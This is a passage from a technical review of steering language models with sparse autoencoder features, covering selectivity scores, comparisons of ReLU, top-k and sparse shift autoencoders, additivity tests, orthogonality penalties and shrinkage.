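| Present | −3 | +3 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Passive | +2 | −2 | +4 | −4 |
| Active | −1 | +1 | −2 | +2 |

Selectivity is computed along a row. The passive feature moves its own value by 4 and the two tenses by 2 each, so its selectivity is $4/(2+2) = 1$. Independence is computed down a column. The two tense features move the passive voice by only 1 and 0.5, so its independence is $4/1.5 \approx 2.7$. In this example, other features have fairly little effect on the passive voice, but steering with the passive feature also disturbs the tense.

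Both selectivity scores can exceed 1 because the denominator leaves out the feature's own concept. Each score is a ratio of wanted to unwanted change, so it would be infinite for a feature with no side effects.

A selectivity score below 1 can look worse than it is because its denominator is the sum of the unwanted changes. A voice or tense feature has nine values outside its own concept, a sentiment feature has eight and a domain feature has seven, for an average of eight over the eleven features. With eight such values, a selectivity of 0.84 means that the average unwanted change is $1/(8 \times 0.84)$, or about 15%, of the intended one. At 0.29, it is about 43%. These percentages are illustrative and don't come from the study. The unwanted changes still add up to 1.2 times the intended change at 0.84 and 3.4 times at 0.29.

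The scores don't account for the sign or size of a change, which limits what comparing them can show. A feature that pushed its own value down would score as well as one that pushed it up. The full tables of effects are needed to rule this out, and they show that the targets rise. A feature that barely moves anything can also be highly selective but of no use for steering.

A side effect on tense counts twice, moreover, once for the past and once for the present, whereas the intended change counts only once.

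The use of log-probabilities may matter too. The first version of the study has them in its formulas, although its charts show log-odds. Suppose steering raises science from 25% to 95% and cuts the past tense from 50% to 5%. Selectivity with respect to tense would be 0.69 in log-odds but 0.45 in log-probabilities, because the log-probability of a value that starts at 25% can rise by at most 1.39, while the loss for the past tense has no limit. If the calculation follows the formulas exactly, strong steering by itself lowers the score.

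### Scores for ReLU and top-k SAEs

With features chosen by correlation, top-k SAEs steered more selectively than ReLU SAEs in both models. When the correlation between science and positive sentiment in the SAEs' training data was 0.1, mean selectivity on Pythia-70M was 0.29 for ReLU and 0.84 for top-k. On Gemma-2-2B, it was 0.25 for ReLU and 0.45 for top-k. By the same rough conversion as before, the average unwanted change on Gemma-2-2B was half the intended change for ReLU and a little over a quarter of it for top-k.

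The difference is clear, but even the best of these means reflects a good deal of interference. The difference also depends on how the features were picked.

In the first version, Mueller and colleagues picked features by gradient attribution. They trained a probe on the final layer to detect a concept value, calculated how sensitive the probe's output was to each SAE feature, and multiplied that sensitivity by the feature's activation. The product approximates how much the probe's output would fall if the feature were switched off. This method selects features for their influence on the output rather than their correlation with the input.

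The table gives the scores from that first version, for SAEs trained at correlations of 0.1 and 0.9. Each entry is the mean over features or concept values, with the highest single score in parentheses. SSAE stands for sparse shift autoencoder.

| Model | SAE | Selectivity at 0.1 | Selectivity at 0.9 | Independence at 0.1 | Independence at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | ReLU | 0.30 (0.89) | 0.30 (0.89) | 0.31 (0.48) | 0.30 (0.50) |
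| Pythia-70M | Top-k | 0.27 (0.74) | 0.30 (0.61) | 0.29 (0.76) | 0.36 (1.00) |
| Pythia-70M | SSAE | 0.33 (0.85) | 0.62 (2.74) | 0.28 (0.76) | 0.42 (1.41) |
| Gemma-2-2B | ReLU | 0.25 (1.16) | 0.25 (1.06) | 0.21 (0.47) | 0.23 (0.62) |
| Gemma-2-2B | Top-k | 0.25 (1.21) | 0.32 (1.01) | 0.21 (0.75) | 0.33 (0.76) |
| Gemma-2-2B | SSAE | 0.30 (0.75) | 0.25 (0.98) | 0.22 (0.29) | 0.21 (0.51) |

In this version, top-k SAEs do not have the advantage they have in the revised version. At a correlation of 0.1, ReLU is slightly ahead on Pythia-70M and the two are level on Gemma-2-2B. The ReLU means are almost the same in both versions, so nearly all of the difference comes from top-k, whose mean selectivity on Pythia-70M is 0.27 in one and 0.84 in the other.

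The revised version keeps the gradient method as a check. Features chosen that way had larger effects and slightly lower selectivity, and they also changed unrelated concepts in both models. Such a slight difference doesn't readily explain the fall from 0.84 to 0.27, so something besides the selection method may have changed between the versions. The number of training sentences changed from 382,884 to 382,459, but that small difference is unlikely to matter by itself.

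If the selection method explains most of the gap, the reason may be that features that strongly affect the output tend to affect many things. A top-k SAE may contain both a narrow feature that tracks a concept closely and a broader one that steers the concept more strongly. In an SAE where half of the features are active on any sentence, there may be no narrow feature for either method to find. Nobody has tested this on these SAEs, but it would explain why the ReLU scores hardly changed.

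Selectivity varies widely between features. On Gemma-2-2B, the most selective ReLU feature scored 1.16 against a mean of 0.25. If the mean covers all eleven features, the other ten average only 0.16, which means their unwanted change averages nearly 80% of the intended one. A researcher who tested only the best feature would think far better of the SAE than one who tested the rest.

Results for a single pair of concepts can also be misleading. Across all pairs, Gemma-2-2B's features interfered with other concepts more than Pythia-70M's did. But when Mueller and colleagues varied the steering strength for only the science and positive sentiment features, the two were more often independent in Gemma-2-2B than in Pythia-70M.

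### Correlated training data

Steering scores did not consistently fall when two concepts occurred together more often in an SAE's training data, although one would expect them to. Between correlations of 0.1 and 0.9, mean selectivity in the table fell in only one of six cases, the SSAE on Gemma-2-2B. It stayed the same for ReLU in both models and rose in the other three cases. Mean independence rose in four cases and fell by 0.01 in two.

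This is weaker evidence of robustness than it might seem, because the means cover all eleven values and the training data links only two of them, science and positive sentiment. The science feature could also start to carry positive sentiment without moving the mean by much. The results do show that correlated training data can't be the main cause of the side effects, because the side effects are already present at 0.1.

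Mueller and colleagues repeated the experiment with a link between past tense and passive voice. ReLU SAEs behaved much as before, but top-k SAEs more often suppressed unrelated concepts, as if the concepts were mutually exclusive. Some negative effects are unavoidable within a concept, because raising one value lowers another, but tense and voice don't exclude each other. Selectivity counts increases and decreases alike, so it would not reveal this change.

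### Sparse shift autoencoders

SSAEs are an interesting comparison because there is a mathematical argument that their features should separate concepts. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2025) bases this argument on the observation that two texts usually differ in fewer concepts than either contains. Its example is a pair of descriptions of spectacle frames, one pretty, pink, round and matte, and the other ugly, grey, round and metallic. Each description involves five concepts, counting the object itself, but only three change.

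An SSAE therefore takes the difference between two activations as its input. Suppose that activations are linear in the concepts, $z = Ac$, where $c$ lists the strength of every concept and the columns of $A$ are the concept directions. Whatever the two texts share then cancels out:

$$\delta^z = \tilde z - z = A(\tilde c - c) = A\,\delta^c .$$

The encoder $r$ and the decoder $q$ are both linear apart from constant offsets, with no ReLU and no top-k step. Training looks for the pair that reconstructs the differences best while using few features on average:

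$$\min_{r,q}\ \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \delta^z - q(r(\delta^z))\rVert_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\,\lVert r(\delta^z)\rVert_0 \le \beta .$$

The expression $\lVert\cdot\rVert_0$ counts the nonzero entries. This count is hard to optimize, so training limits the sum of the absolute values instead.

Without the limit, reconstruction alone would not separate the concepts. For two concepts with directions $h_1$ and $h_2$, a decoder with those directions reconstructs every difference perfectly, but so does a decoder with the directions $h_1 + h_2$ and $h_1 - h_2$. Steering with either of the second decoder's directions changes both concepts. Joshi and colleagues show that, in general, training without the limit recovers the concept directions only up to an arbitrary invertible mixture, so each learned direction may change every concept that varies in the data.

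When two texts differ only in the first concept, the clean decoder needs one feature to describe the difference, while the mixed decoder needs two, since $h_1 = \tfrac12(h_1+h_2) + \tfrac12(h_1-h_2)$. If both concepts change by unequal amounts, each decoder needs two. The clean decoder therefore uses fewer features on average, and a tight enough limit on the number of features used rules out the mixed decoder.

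The argument would break down if the two concepts often changed by exactly the same amount, because the mixed decoder could then describe the difference with the single direction $h_1 + h_2$. Joshi and colleagues exclude this by assuming that the sizes of the changes vary continuously, so exact ties practically never happen. They need several further assumptions:

- The activations are linear in the concepts.
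- The concepts that vary have linearly independent directions, so there can't be more of them than the activation has dimensions.
- The changes in the data are varied enough to span all of these concepts.
- For any concept, each of the others changes in at least some pairs where that concept stays the same.
- The limit $\beta$ equals the true average number of concepts that change.

Under these conditions, the learned decoder directions are the true concept directions, up to their order and scale. Correlated concepts can still be separated unless they always change together. This fits the correlational results, where SSAE scores stayed steady until the correlation reached 1.

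The conditions are hard to meet exactly. Nobody knows the right value of $\beta$ for real text, so Joshi and colleagues choose the value that gives the most consistent features across random seeds. Labels such as past and present also don't vary continuously, although how strongly a model represents them may.

In their developers' experiments, SSAEs had the largest advantage over conventional SAEs where concepts were correlated. On a data set that pairs English words with their French or German translations, the SSAE for Gemma-2-2B had a mean correlation coefficient of 0.90, compared with 0.55 for a top-k SAE and 0.51 for a ReLU SAE. The gap was much smaller on data sets where only the language or only the gender of a word changed, at roughly 0.9 against 0.83 to 0.85. On Pythia-70M, however, all the conventional SAEs scored higher than the SSAE on a data set about sycophancy, the tendency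 to tell users what they want to hear.

Joshi and colleagues judged steering by the cosine similarity between a learned direction and the actual difference between two texts that differ in one concept. SSAE directions were generally closer to the actual difference. They were also better at making Gemma-2-2B use female pronouns in sentences about people in mostly male professions, which took stronger steering with a public Gemma Scope SAE. The generated word-pair data sets contain only around 100 to 200 samples each, and Joshi and colleagues do not claim that SSAEs are better in general. They also warn about correlational scores, because when the SSAEs had more features than there were varying concepts, the mean correlation coefficient dropped substantially while steering accuracy rose.

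SSAEs did less well in the broader steering test, even though two of the method's developers, Joshi and Sridhar, also worked on that study. In the first version's table, SSAEs have the highest mean selectivity at a correlation of 0.1 in both models, but only by 0.03 on Pythia-70M and 0.05 on Gemma-2-2B. Their best mean is 0.62, on Pythia-70M at a correlation of 0.9, compared with 0.25 on Gemma-2-2B. One feature with a score of 2.74 accounts for much of that 0.62, and the other ten average about 0.41.

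The comparison isn't fair in any case, because Mueller and colleagues trained the SSAEs on the final layer and the other SAEs on the middle layer. They chose the final layer for the SSAEs because the assumption that concepts are linear has better theoretical support there. They acknowledge the confound and report that the other designs tended to do worse in pilot experiments when trained on the final layer.

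The difference in layers also affects how far a change can spread. SSAE directions are added at the final layer, where the probes also read, so no later layers can pass the change on to other concepts. A change at the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B still passes through about half of the network. This should favor SSAEs, which makes their small lead less impressive. It also means that their remaining side effects must come from the learned directions themselves or from how the probes respond to them.

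### The confound between activation rule and sparsity

The ReLU and top-k SAEs share the same layer and sentences, but they ended up at opposite extremes of sparsity, which complicates the comparison. The table combines the revised selectivity scores with the SAEs' properties at a correlation of 0.1.

| Model | SAE | Features active | Variance explained | Mean selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | ReLU | 45% | 99.7% | 0.29 |
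| Pythia-70M | Top-k | 2.4% | 94.4% | 0.84 |
| Gemma-2-2B | ReLU | 50% | 98.6% | 0.25 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Top-k | 0.6% | 78.1% | 0.45 |

The active share is about 19 times as large for ReLU as for top-k on Pythia-70M, and about 80 times as large on Gemma-2-2B. The gap is similar at the other levels of correlation. Because the top-k autoencoders are far sparser in every row of the table, these results don't separate the effect of top-k from the effect of sparsity.

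Either the activation rule or sparsity could plausibly explain the difference in selectivity. A top-k feature is active only when its value is among the k largest, which might favor features with a narrow meaning. If each feature of a dense SAE holds only a small part of every concept, even the best feature for a concept may have a small effect on its target compared with its side effects, whatever the activation rule.

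A ReLU SAE doesn't have to be this dense. The public ReLU SAE for Pythia-70M is far sparser and still explains 99.5% of the variance in these sentences. Comparing that SAE with a top-k SAE of similar sparsity would be a better test of the activation rule's effect, but the scores above don't include that comparison. Controlled comparisons of architectures at fixed sparsity levels exist for other models and tasks.

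Reconstruction also differs, most of all on Gemma-2-2B. The test adds back the part of the activation that the features miss, so leaving it out causes no side effects. But the top-k features describe less of the activation than the ReLU features do, and some of what they leave out could be what makes a feature hard to steer without side effects. If so, the top-k features are more selective partly because they cover less of the activation.

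The scores also can't separate out differences in steering strength. Steering at five times a feature's maximum activation pushes the model further when that maximum is larger, and the ReLU penalty shrinks activations while top-k doesn't. The two designs may therefore push the model by different amounts, and side effects may not grow in proportion to the push. Comparing the designs at equal effect on the target concept would avoid this problem.

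### From probe readings to generated text

The test covers three concepts besides the one a feature is meant to change. If steering with a sentiment feature also made the text more formal or less fluent, none of the four probes would detect it. Adding concepts to the test can only lower a selectivity score, because each new value adds to the denominator without changing the numerator. The scores are optimistic in that sense, and they can't be compared with scores from a study that uses a different number of concepts.

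The artificial sentences could bias the result in either direction. An SAE trained on them has fewer concepts to separate than one trained on books and web pages, but it also sees far fewer contexts from which to learn that two concepts are distinct. Mueller and colleagues regard the study as a way to find out when and why steering fails, and leave measuring how often it fails in practice to larger benchmarks.

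The selectivity and independence scores also rely entirely on probes, and steering can change a probe's output without changing the text the model writes. The study includes a few samples of generated text. Given the opening "Once upon a time," unsteered Gemma-2-2B wrote an anecdote about a box of pencils. When the top-k feature for science was turned up, it wrote about a girl born with a genetic disorder, which fits science fairly well. When the SAE had been trained on data in which science and positive sentiment always occurred together, the girl had a heart condition and was also brave.

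A similar pair comes from a ReLU SAE on Pythia-70M. Steering with the positive-sentiment feature produced a repetitive phrase about the most important part of a process. Steering with its counterpart from the fully correlated data produced a sentence about materials in an air-conditioning system, which is closer to science than to positive sentiment. Mueller and colleagues observed that SAEs trained on fully correlated concepts tended to change several concepts in the output. The samples illustrate this, but one continuation per condition can't show how often it happens or whether ReLU and top-k features differ in the text they produce.

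## Why effects that add up can still reach the wrong concepts

Interactions between features can't be the main cause of steering's side effects, such as a change in tense when steering a sentiment feature. Mueller and colleagues tested this by steering two features at once. If one feature altered what the other does inside the model, their joint effect should differ from the sum of their separate effects, but the joint effect was almost identical to the sum.

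### The additivity test

Two features are disjoint if the effect of steering them together equals the sum of their separate effects. For a concept value $z$ and features $f_1$ and $f_2$, this means

$$\log p(z \mid f_1, f_2) - \log p(z) = \big[\log p(z \mid f_1) - \log p(z)\big] + \big[\log p(z \mid f_2) - \log p(z)\big],$$

where $p(z \mid f_1)$ is the probability that a probe gives to $z$ while $f_1$ is steered. In practice, Mueller and colleagues use log-odds, which are more likely to add up when a probability is close to 0 or 1.

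Selectivity and independence concern which concepts change, while disjointness concerns whether the joint effect of steering several features equals the sum of their separate effects. Suppose a science feature raises the log-odds of science by 3, and a past-tense feature raises the same log-odds by 1. If steering both raises them by 4, the features are disjoint, although the past-tense feature isn't selective. Now suppose the past-tense feature has no effect on science by itself but doubles the effect of the science feature. It would look selective when tested alone, but the pair would not be disjoint.

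Mueller and colleagues steered each feature at 0.1, 0.5, 1, 2 and 5 times its largest training activation. They added up the changes from steering two features in separate runs and compared the sum with the change from steering both in one run. The table gives the $R^2$ between the summed and actual changes, where 1 is perfect agreement. Each cell has the value for SAEs trained at a concept correlation of 0.1, followed by the value at 0.9.

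| SAE | Science, Pythia-70M | Science, Gemma-2-2B | Positive sentiment, Pythia-70M | Positive sentiment, Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.99, 1.00 | 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Top-k | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.99, 1.00 | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.98, 0.99 |
| SSAE | 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00, 1.00 |

Mueller and colleagues had expected features to be less disjoint when their concepts were highly correlated in training, but the scores did not fall.

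The SSAE row is weak evidence. There are no layers between these features and the probes, and both the decoder and the probe's raw scores are linear, so additivity is nearly guaranteed. The ReLU and top-k results are more informative because those features act at the middle layer.

The table covers only two of the eleven concept values. A high $R^2$ is also easier to reach when one feature has most of the effect, because the sum then hardly differs from that feature's effect alone. Since the largest strength is 50 times the smallest, the largest changes probably dominate the score, which could hide small interactions at low strengths.

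Mueller and colleagues describe disjoint features as acting on non-overlapping subspaces, but the formula doesn't test whether the subspaces overlap. In a fully linear system, even two features with the same decoder direction would satisfy it.

### A linear example

Suppose a model has a two-dimensional activation and two features with orthogonal decoder directions, $d_1 = (1, 0)$ and $d_2 = (0, 1)$. The later layers score each concept by taking the dot product of the activation with that concept's readout vector. The readout vectors are $w_{\text{past}} = (1, -0.5)$ for past tense and $w_{\text{pos}} = (-0.5, 1)$ for positive sentiment.

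Adding $4d_1$ changes the past-tense score by $4 \times 1 = 4$ and the sentiment score by $4 \times (-0.5) = -2$. The other rows are calculated the same way.

| Added to the activation | Past tense | Positive sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| $4d_1$ | +4 | −2 |
| $4d_2$ | −2 | +4 |
| $4d_1 + 4d_2$, sum of the rows above | +2 | +2 |
| $4d_1 + 4d_2$, computed directly | +2 | +2 |

The effects add up exactly, so the features are disjoint. Yet each feature changes the other concept by half as much as its own. In general, the change in concept $j$ is

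$$\Delta_j = w_j \cdot (\alpha_1 d_1 + \alpha_2 d_2) = \alpha_1\, w_j \cdot d_1 + \alpha_2\, w_j \cdot d_2 .$$

The effects add for any directions and readouts, but steering is selective only if each $d_i$ is orthogonal to the readouts of all the other concepts. Neither condition involves the angle between $d_1$ and $d_2$.

Additivity makes it possible to cancel side effects. For example, adding $4d_1 + 2d_2$ raises past tense by 3 and leaves sentiment unchanged. *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2024) applies this idea to Gemma-2-2B. It fits a linear map from steering vectors to their effects on all SAE features, then uses the map to construct a vector that raises one feature while changing the others as little as possible.

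A real model isn't linear, but a linear estimate can be good for one feature at a time. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) compares such estimates with measured steering effects in 756 cases. The estimate had the right sign in 753 cases when the feature moved by two standard deviations, and in 712 when it moved by ten.

### Training decoder directions to be orthogonal

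Several methods try to separate features by making their decoder directions more nearly orthogonal. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *OrtSAE*, add a penalty to the training of a BatchTopK SAE:

$$L_{\text{orth}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\max_{j \neq i}\ \cos(d_i, d_j)\Big)^2 .$$

For each feature, the penalty is the squared cosine between its direction and the most similar other feature's direction. Comparing all pairs would be too slow, so each training step divides the features at random into groups of 8,192 and searches only within each group.

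On Gemma-2-2B, with 65,536 features and an L0 of 70, absorption was 65% lower than in an ordinary BatchTopK SAE. Composition, where independent concepts such as "red" and "square" merge into one feature, was 15% lower. Both are improvements in representation, though reconstruction was slightly worse. The features were about as easy to interpret.

Korznikov and colleagues ran three tests that intervene on the model's activations or the SAE's features. In spurious correlation removal, they switched off features for a misleading cue, such as gender in a classifier of professions, and OrtSAE improved the score by 6%. It also modestly improved the score on targeted probe perturbation, a test Chanin found to be noisy. RAVEL, the closest of the three to a selectivity test, transfers one attribute of an entity, such as a city's country, and checks whether unrelated attributes stay the same. OrtSAE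 did no better on RAVEL than the other SAEs.

They also compared OrtSAE with Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested dictionaries of increasing size so that the smallest has to capture broad concepts. At layer 20 of two models, again with an L0 of 70, the scores were:

| Model | SAE | Mean cosine to the nearest direction | Spurious correlation removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | ReLU | 0.549 | 0.144 |
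| Gemma-2-2B | BatchTopK | 0.354 | 0.308 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Matryoshka | 0.148 | 0.385 |
| Gemma-2-2B | OrtSAE | 0.112 | 0.322 |
| Llama-3-8B | ReLU | 0.517 | 0.060 |
| Llama-3-8B | BatchTopK | 0.327 | 0.103 |
| Llama-3-8B | Matryoshka | 0.149 | 0.191 |
| Llama-3-8B | OrtSAE | 0.107 | 0.151 |

SAEs with a lot of overlap do worst, but the most orthogonal SAE isn't the best in either model. Very similar directions may be a symptom of poorly separated features, in which case pushing the directions further apart would bring only part of the benefit.

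Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, come closer to testing steering. They fine-tuned a top-k SAE with an orthogonality penalty, inserted it in the middle of Gemma-2-2B, and fine-tuned the language model around it on math problems. They then swapped one first-name feature for another. In a problem about Mike, for example, they switched off the Mike feature and added the feature for a different name. They tried every ordered pair of 12 names on 30 problems, for a total of 3,960 cases.

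With the strictest penalty, the new name appeared in 74.9% of the answers, compared with 62.2% without a penalty. Accuracy on the problems did not differ significantly. In a smaller test on Llama-3.2-1B, the new name also appeared more often as the penalty increased.

However, the appearance of the new name shows only whether steering reaches its target, and the evidence that steering spares other concepts is weaker. Miller and colleagues measured how much of the original answer's wording survived the swap. That share rose only from 0.763 to 0.773 under the strictest penalty, and it fell to 0.746 and 0.730 under the two milder ones. Fine-tuning the language model may also have helped it use the new directions, so the result may not carry over to an SAE trained on an unchanged model.

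Miller and colleagues also prove an upper bound on how far an intervention's result can be from an ideal, isolated one. If every direction has length 1, the part of the bound caused by moving feature $j$ by $\delta$ is proportional to

$$\delta^2 \sum_{k \neq j} (d_k \cdot d_j)^2 .$$

This term is zero when $d_j$ is orthogonal to all other directions. But the proof assumes that the model reads each concept with the same direction the decoder uses to write it. The linear example breaks this assumption, which is why its orthogonal features still have side effects.

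Even under the assumption, the term can't be zero for a wide SAE. With $n$ directions in $d$ dimensions, the sum, averaged over all features, is at least $n/d - 1$. For the Gemma SAE, with 65,536 features and 2,304 dimensions, this lower bound is about 27. The sum is large even though each overlap can be small, with a typical cosine of about 0.02, because there are tens of thousands of overlaps.

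An orthogonality penalty can also make steering less selective. In the linear example, the direction that changes only tense is $(1, 0.5)$, and the one that changes only sentiment is $(0.5, 1)$. Their cosine is 0.8, so both penalties would push these two selective directions apart. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) proposes a penalty closer to the condition for selective steering, because it makes each feature's decoder direction orthogonal to the encoder directions of other features. But the model's later layers may not use the activation the way the encoder does.

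The angle between two directions also leaves out how often their features are active together. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, define the interference between two features in the reconstruction as

$$I_{ij} = (d_i \cdot d_j)\ \mathbb{E}[z_i z_j],$$

which is zero for features that are never active on the same token, whatever their angle. An SAE can therefore let such features overlap at little cost to reconstruction. Steering can expose the overlap, because clamping a feature on every token makes it active alongside features that it rarely accompanies in ordinary text. *C²R* (2026) takes activity into account during training with a penalty that depends on how strongly similar features activate, and it can be combined with OrtSAE.

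None of these studies steers orthogonally trained features one at a time and measures the effect on a set of unrelated, labeled concepts, which Mueller and colleagues did for ordinary SAEs. They suggest that methods optimizing for orthogonality may not recover independent mechanisms, and they recommend training directly for selective effects.

### Where effects stop adding up

Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, prove that effects add exactly if everything after the steered layer acts as a linear function plus a constant on the activations being tested. Strong steering should violate this condition, partly because transformers rescale the activation to a standard size before each attention component and MLP. Adding an orthogonal vector as long as the activation itself shrinks the original content by 29% after rescaling. Adding two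 such vectors, also orthogonal to each other, shrinks it by 42%, while the separate effects sum to about 59%. Mueller and colleagues still found additive effects when steering at up to five times a feature's maximum, but even that may be small compared with the whole activation.

Whether effects add also depends on what is measured. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) measures the distance between a steered model's feature activations and those of a reference dataset. As steering gets stronger, this distance falls to a minimum and then rises, roughly along a parabola. If steering either of two features alone reaches the minimum, steering both could overshoot it, even if the shifts in the activations add perfectly.

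More features also mean more possible interactions, since two features form one pair but 16 form 120. Ma and colleagues took the 16 most active SAE features on a prompt, removed different subsets of them, and fitted an additive model, which gives each feature a fixed effect. They tested six behaviors in Gemma-3-4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and the additive model usually worked well. For subject-verb agreement in Mistral-7B, it left about 2% of the variation in a typical prompt unexplained. That rose to 12% when they replaced the SAE directions with random rotations of them, which span the same space and have the same sum. The SAE directions had more additive effects than the rotated ones in all 18 combinations of model and behavior, so their additivity isn't just a result of the language model being nearly linear. Removing only half of each feature's contribution made the effects more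 additive in eight of nine settings, which fits the expectation that weaker interventions interact less.

Adding features gave a very different result. Ma and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B with combinations of 16 published SAE features, each at a different layer, and measured the overall response on 1,400 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test.

| Prediction from | Variation left unexplained | Rank correlation with the actual response |
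|---|---|---|
| Single-feature effects | 64% | 0.59 |
| Single-feature and pairwise effects | 39% | 0.78 |

The additive model left almost two thirds of the variation unexplained, compared with at most 2% in the two-feature test of Mueller and colleagues. The two experiments differ in more than the number of features. Steering at an early layer changes the activations that steering at later layers acts on, and performance on test questions is a less direct measure than a linear probe. The result therefore shows that researchers who combine features this way can't rely on tests of each feature alone, but not how many features in a single layer it takes for additivity to fail.

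Comparisons of joint and single steering also need to match the total size of the change. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) adds several decoder directions of length 1 with the same coefficient. Three nearly orthogonal directions in a Gemma model have a combined length of about 1.72, so the joint change is about 72% larger than a single one. This difference alone could make the joint result stronger or weaker.

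In studies of ordinary steering vectors, which don't come from SAEs, combinations often fail. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026), each trait becomes weaker as more are added, and with four traits, most methods either fail to express the traits or produce the opposite of what was intended. Such failures can occur without interactions between the vectors. *ORBIT* (2026) reports a cosine of −0.45 between the vectors for a concise and an expert tone, so each partly cancels the other when they are summed. This cancellation is additive, so testing each vector separately could have predicted it if the tests had measured both tones.

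## How the ReLU and top-k rules shape what a feature captures

Mueller and colleagues' top-k features steered more selectively than their ReLU features, but their top-k SAEs were also far sparser. The activation rule could still matter by itself, because it determines which inputs activate a feature and how strongly, though other parts of the training setup also affect both.

### Thresholds and rankings

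In both kinds of SAE, the encoder computes a score for each feature, the pre-activation $w_i \cdot x + b_i$, where $w_i$ is the feature's encoder direction and $b_i$ is an offset. A ReLU feature is active wherever its score is positive, regardless of the other features. This region is everything on one side of a flat boundary, so it is convex. If the feature is active at two points, it is also active everywhere on the straight line between them.

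Under top-k, a feature is active only if its score is both positive and among the $k$ largest. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* calls it rank interference when a feature with a positive score stays inactive because other features score higher. The region where a top-k feature is active can consist of several pieces and need not be convex.

Suppose that activations have two entries, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and that an SAE has three features with these scores:

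$$A = x_1, \qquad B = x_1 + x_2 + 1, \qquad C = x_1 - x_2 + 1 .$$

Feature A stands for positive sentiment, and its score is 2 on all three of the tokens below.

| Activation | A | B | C | Active under ReLU | Active under top-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 2 | 5 | 1 | A, B, C | A, B |
| (2, 0) | 2 | 3 | 3 | A, B, C | B, C |
| (2, −2) | 2 | 1 | 5 | A, B, C | A, C |

The middle activation lies halfway between the other two, but top-2 switches feature A off there, so someone who read only the active features would conclude that this token has no positive sentiment. The gap also makes steering uneven, because clamping A to 10 adds 8 times its decoder direction on the outer two tokens, where A was 2, and 10 times on the middle one, where A was 0. With ReLU, clamping would add the same amount on all three.

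Rank interference also occurs in real SAEs. The same paper examines a top-k SAE for Gemma-2-2B with about 4,000 features, 40 of them active per token. The main feature for words starting with "s" was inactive on 682 tokens that do start with "s". On 306 of those, a feature for the fragment "st" was active in its place, which is a form of absorption. In top-k SAEs, the general feature usually had a positive score in such cases, but $k$ other features outranked it.

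Competition can also make a feature more precise. A single ReLU feature can isolate a concept only if one flat boundary separates all of the concept's examples from everything else. Several ReLU features together can isolate a concept surrounded by others, since each can exclude a different part of the surroundings. On artificial two-dimensional data, the best single ReLU feature identified a surrounded concept with an F1 score of 0.405, where 1 means no misses and no false alarms. Requiring seven features to be active together raised the score to 0.887. With top-k, the best single feature scored 0.441, and requiring three to be active together raised the score to 0.958.

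On real data, the 15 concepts tested were ten image classes and the five possible star ratings of Yelp reviews. Of these, 13 needed more than one ReLU feature to reach their best ReLU score. But for 12 of the 15, a single top-k feature gave the best score of either design. *A Geometric View* attributes this to competing features, which add boundaries around a top-k feature's region.

Those boundaries may not help with steering, because they come from the competing features' encoder directions, not from the chosen feature's decoder direction.

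### Linear and angular separability

*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana et al., 2025) argues that each activation rule builds in an assumption about how the language model arranges its concepts. For a feature to be active for only one concept, the region where it is active must match the region the concept occupies. ReLU and JumpReLU features are active on one side of a flat boundary, so they suit linearly separable concepts, which such a boundary can divide from other concepts. Top-k features suit concepts that differ in angle.

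If the offsets are zero, doubling an activation doubles every score and leaves the ranking unchanged. Top-k therefore selects features by the activation's direction, regardless of its length. Two concepts that share a direction and differ only in strength would activate the same features.

Top-k also assumes that all concepts are about equally complex, because $k$ is the same for every token. Earlier research found that language models represent some concepts along a single direction, but represent the days of the week as a circle, which takes up two dimensions. To test top-k's assumption, Hindupur and colleagues generated five clusters of points that spread over 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. Top-k SAEs explained 80% of the variance in a cluster only when $k$ was larger than the cluster's number of dimensions. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs used more features for the more complex clusters and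 stayed above 80% for nearly all of them.

The evidence on separability supports the claim about ReLU better than the claim about top-k. Hindupur and colleagues trained SAEs on two-dimensional clusters, some of which a straight line could separate from the rest. The best ReLU and JumpReLU features identified a separable cluster perfectly, with an F1 score of 1, but scored no more than 0.5 on one that wasn't separable. Top-k features scored about the same on both, as one would expect if they don't need linear separability, but both scores were rather low. Hindupur and colleagues' own distance-based design, SpADE, scored 1 on each.

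These concepts are all mutually exclusive, but others can overlap, as when a sentence is both positive and in the past tense. Hindupur and colleagues expect the underlying argument to hold for overlapping concepts too, but they did not test this.

Their account doesn't explain why top-k features steered more selectively in Mueller and colleagues' experiments. Linear probes showed that the four concepts in those experiments are close to linearly separable at the middle layer, so the ReLU SAEs should have done well if separability were the deciding factor. They probably did worse for another reason, such as their low sparsity.

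### Shrinkage

The two rules also give active features different values, because the ReLU penalty makes every value a little too small, an effect known as shrinkage. Suppose that an activation contains a concept's direction, of length 1, with strength $a$, and that one feature with the same direction has to represent it with the value $z$. The loss is

$$(a - z)^2 + \lambda z ,$$

which is smallest at $z = a - \lambda/2$, or at zero if that number is negative. With $\lambda = 0.4$, the best value is always 0.2 too low. A strength of 2.0 becomes 1.8, a loss of 10%, while a strength of 0.5 becomes 0.3, a loss of 40%. Anything below 0.2 disappears.

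Zhu and colleagues derive the general version of this result by treating the encoder as a single step toward the best sparse code for an activation. With a penalty on the sum of the feature values, this step subtracts a constant from every score and sets negative results to zero. With a penalty on the number of active features, the step becomes JumpReLU, and with a fixed limit on that number it becomes top-k. JumpReLU and top-k both keep the full value of any feature that passes.

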